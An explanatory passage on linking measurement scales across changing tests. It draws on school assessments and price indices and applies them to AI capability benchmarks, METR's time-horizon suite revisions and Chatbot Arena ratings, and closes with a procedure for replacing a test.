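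An anchor can change difficulty even when its wording stays the same. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks American pupils' attainment, seemed to show that reading among 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen sharply in two years. Few experts believed that reading had declined so much so quickly. The assessment had reused questions from 1984, but had changed their order, their timing and the material around them. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick investigated the anomaly for the Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990).

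The key evidence came from a 1988 experiment in which randomly equivalent groups of pupils took either the 1984 or the 1986 version, so any difference between the groups had to come from the materials and procedures or from chance. Pupils did worse with the 1986 version, which explained much of the apparent fall. The published long-term trend in reading leaves out 1986. The National Assessment now keeps one series with largely unchanged materials for the long-term trend and another that it updates as the curriculum changes. The experiment was possible only because the organisation could still give the old version exactly as before. An AI developer that has deleted the software for running an old benchmark can't check a suspicious break this way.

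### Baskets of prices

Statisticians who measure inflation have the same dilemma. A fixed basket of goods shows what last year's purchases would cost now, but it ignores substitution, the switch that shoppers make to whatever has become cheaper. A chained index updates the basket every period and multiplies the changes together. That keeps it current, but it can drift. Suppose a household buys only coffee and tea, and coffee goes on sale for a month:

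| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of coffee | £4 | £2 | £4 |
| Price of tea | £4 | £4 | £4 |
| Packets of coffee bought | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Packets of tea bought | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The month 1 basket costs £80 in month 1, £60 in month 2 and £80 in month 3. The fixed basket therefore gives the right answer for month 3, but it understates the benefit of the sale in month 2. It shows a 25% fall, whereas the goods the household bought that month cost 43% less than they would have in month 1.

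A chained index that always uses the previous month's purchases also falls by 25% in month 2. For month 3, it uses the month 2 basket, which is mostly coffee. The cost of that basket rises by 75%, from £80 to £140. Since 0.75 × 1.75 is about 1.31, the index ends up 31% higher than in month 1 although every price is back where it began, a problem called chain drift.

A better formula for each link only partly solves the problem. The Fisher index averages two comparisons, one using the earlier month's purchases and one using the later month's. The chained Fisher index still ends up 9.5% too low, because the household has filled its cupboard with coffee and buys only two packets in month 3. It would return to its starting point if the household went back to its old purchases.

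In 2011 the economists Lorraine Ivancic, Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox proposed a remedy adapted from a method for comparing prices between countries. It compares all the months with each other. To compare months 1 and 3, it uses each month in turn as an intermediate step and takes the geometric mean of the results. Using month 1 or month 3 as the intermediate step is the same as comparing the two months directly, which shows no change. Only the comparison through month 2 shows the 9.5% fall, so the combined error is 3.3%. With ten more ordinary months of data, the error would be 0.8%.

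With this multi-period method, each new month of data changes the estimates for earlier months, and statistics offices generally don't want to revise an index that people have already used to set pensions and wages. They can leave the published figures alone and join each new batch of estimates to the last, but that brings back a little of the chaining.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

AI researchers can also use every available overlap at once, which avoids staking a whole series on one anchor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so many of the models had never taken the same tests. The researchers assumed that

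score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, their expected scores would be 23% and 88%.

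A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. Since only the differences between C and D matter, somebody has to choose a zero point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its α to 1. The method also needs different models to have taken some of the same benchmarks, so they dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. If developers had run one set of benchmarks only on old models and another only on new ones, moving all the new models and benchmarks up the scale together wouldn't change how well the equation fit the scores, so the equation couldn't show any trend between the two groups.

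The equation assumes that one number describes a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. It still works fairly well, explaining about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions tended to involve specialised models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified than its other results predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that used images. If developers stopped running image tests, those Claude models would probably rise on the joint scale without having changed.

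Another assumption is that a benchmark's difficulty stays constant. If its questions leak, the equation treats the higher scores as higher capability. A joint scale limits the damage from a single leak. The average model in the data had about seven scores, so one inflated score would usually change its estimated capability much less than if it were the only score. But adding more public benchmarks helps little when most of them leak.

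Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated it, because hardly any model had yet scored well on these benchmarks and scores near zero are weak evidence of how hard a test is. Later results will correct these estimates, and as with the price index, the corrections will also change the figures for older models. The data are also partly arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding information.

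A joint scale is meant to measure trends longer than any one benchmark can cover. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, and that the pace had increased 1.95-fold from about April 2024. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, arrived. It said the limiting factor in its analysis was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models. But an apparent change of pace in a linked series needs support from other evidence, because when Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, their method still showed an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

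### METR's changing tasks

METR has tried to make a scale that doesn't depend on any particular set of questions. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In principle, anyone can add a new task to the suite by timing people on it, because human completion time puts old and new tasks on the same scale.

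METR (2026) revised the suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also moved the tests from its own software to Inspect, a system developed by the UK AI Security Institute, and remeasured 14 of the 33 models.

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
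| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The estimated horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models mostly rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which means that horizons become 6.9 times as long in a year rather than 4.6 times. The models and years were largely the same, so the difference comes mainly from the tasks. The new estimate lies within the old one's margin of error, but that margin measures how much the result might vary with an entirely different set of tasks, and the old and new suites shared most of theirs.

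METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it considers natural when updating the pool without rigid rules for choosing tasks. It thinks the new suite is better and the change in what the suite measures is worth accepting. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell what the trend would have been if METR had picked another 73 tasks.

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both versions. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because both trends use the same old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR had not remeasured.

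METR separated the effect of the new software, Inspect, from that of the new tasks by running five models on the old tasks with both the old software and Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78 minutes. For both models, average success across the tasks was significantly higher with the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with Inspect, but that difference could have been chance. On the new tasks, each of the three models that METR ran with both systems got almost the same result with either one. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

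The series can also shift when the tasks and models stay the same. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. It also said that results were becoming more sensitive to such modeling choices as models approached the top of the suite. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

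### How good is human time as an anchor?

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend to test how much errors in the human times matter. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

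The trend is steadier because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor cancels out. An error that affects only the long tasks doesn't. Suppose a model's horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every 4 months. If the long tasks take people only two-thirds as long as METR estimated, the final horizon is 10.7 hours and the doubling time is 4.7 months. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause this type of error, and the available data couldn't rule it out.

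Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth in horizons may be partly due to models crossing this flat region.

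It isn't clear which very long tasks should count. METR (2026) noted in January that its suite doesn't come from a well-defined distribution, so reasonable ways of extending it could give quite different trends. For example, all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes a person months involves other people.

METR extended the suite again in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models' horizons at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The doubling time on the January suite was 131 days, or 4.3 months. Progress may well have sped up, but after what happened in January,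 some of the difference could come from the new tasks.

Models did less impressively on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. If METR had mixed these tasks into the main suite, the horizons would probably have dropped, and readers might have thought that models had got worse. Reporting them separately avoids this.

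Even a well-linked scale can fail to represent the work that people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons at an 80% success rate with data from inside AI companies. He used a rule of thumb to convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the joint scale, into horizons. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of this gap is a difference in units, because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites estimates that an expert who knows it could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three to four times. The exact ratios are uncertain, since his OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous and impossible tasks, but horizons are plausibly shorter for real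 work because METR's tasks are cleaner.

### Ratings from contests between models

Some rankings do without a fixed set of questions. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. If R is a model's rating, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

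A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The comparison population is the set of rival models, which changes whenever a model joins or leaves.

The formula adjusts for how strong each rival is, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's strength against every rival. Suppose a model beats cautious rivals 70% of the time and chatty ones 40% of the time, and that both types are rated 1,000. If it meets them equally often, it wins 55% of its contests and has a rating of 1,035. If four-fifths of its rivals are now chatty, it wins 46% and its rating falls to 972, although its answers have not changed.

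Votes determine only the differences between ratings, so the organisers have to fix one point on the scale. Chatbot Arena's published code once set Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weights model, at 1,114. An anchor like this sets the level of the scale, but the voters and their prompts can still change. If voters come to dislike the anchor's style, its rating can't fall, so the ratings of all the other models rise instead.

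A fixed anchor also becomes less informative as other models improve. It would win only about 1 contest in 100 against a model rated 800 points higher. After a thousand such contests, the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 55 points, compared with 11 for two evenly matched models. The scale then depends mostly on contests among the models in between, and errors can build up from one generation to the next. It is sensible to replace the anchor before it becomes too weak to be useful, provided the old and new anchors have first been tested against many of the same models.

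### A procedure for replacing a test

No procedure can guarantee an accurate link, but organisers can avoid the most common mistakes:

1. Fix the rules in advance. Before seeing any new results, the organiser writes down the target population, how it will choose items, which models will be anchors and when it will switch. Otherwise it could try several versions and keep the one with the trend it prefers.
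2. Start the new test while the old one still works. At the top of a test, small differences in score stand for large differences in ability. In log-odds, going from 98% to 99% is as big a step as going from 50% to 67%, so one faulty question can badly distort a link made with a saturated test.
3. Use several anchors of different strengths and from different developers. At least some should have had no chance to see the old test. Where no strong model meets that condition, a private set of questions of the same kind can help to estimate how much exposure has raised the others' scores.
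4. Rerun the old systems on both tests and change one thing at a time, as METR did with its software. This has to happen before the systems disappear. METR managed to run two models on its new tasks shortly before their developer withdrew them, but could no longer test some others. Open-weight anchors are safer because the organiser can keep a copy.
5. Publish both series for the overlap period, with the join clearly marked. METR shows its old and new estimates side by side and keeps a dated log of changes, which is why outsiders can see that the trend became steeper in January.
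6. Report the linking error. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two models on the same test has one of about 2.8. If the models took different tests and the link has a standard error of 3 points, it rises to 4.1. PISA, the OECD's international survey of pupils, already publishes link errors for comparisons between years.

Running two tests doubles much of the labour of evaluating a model, which already takes METR at least one or two weeks. Smaller organisers could rerun only a few well-chosen anchors and accept a wider margin of error. They would then have to report that margin wherever a decision depends on the linked scale, such as whether a model crosses a risk threshold set on the old test.

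If the anchors disagree by more than chance can explain, the two tests probably measure different abilities, or exposure has affected some anchors more than others. If the organiser can't tell which explanation is right, they should end the old series and start a new one. Readers would lose the long trend but could still trust comparisons within each series.
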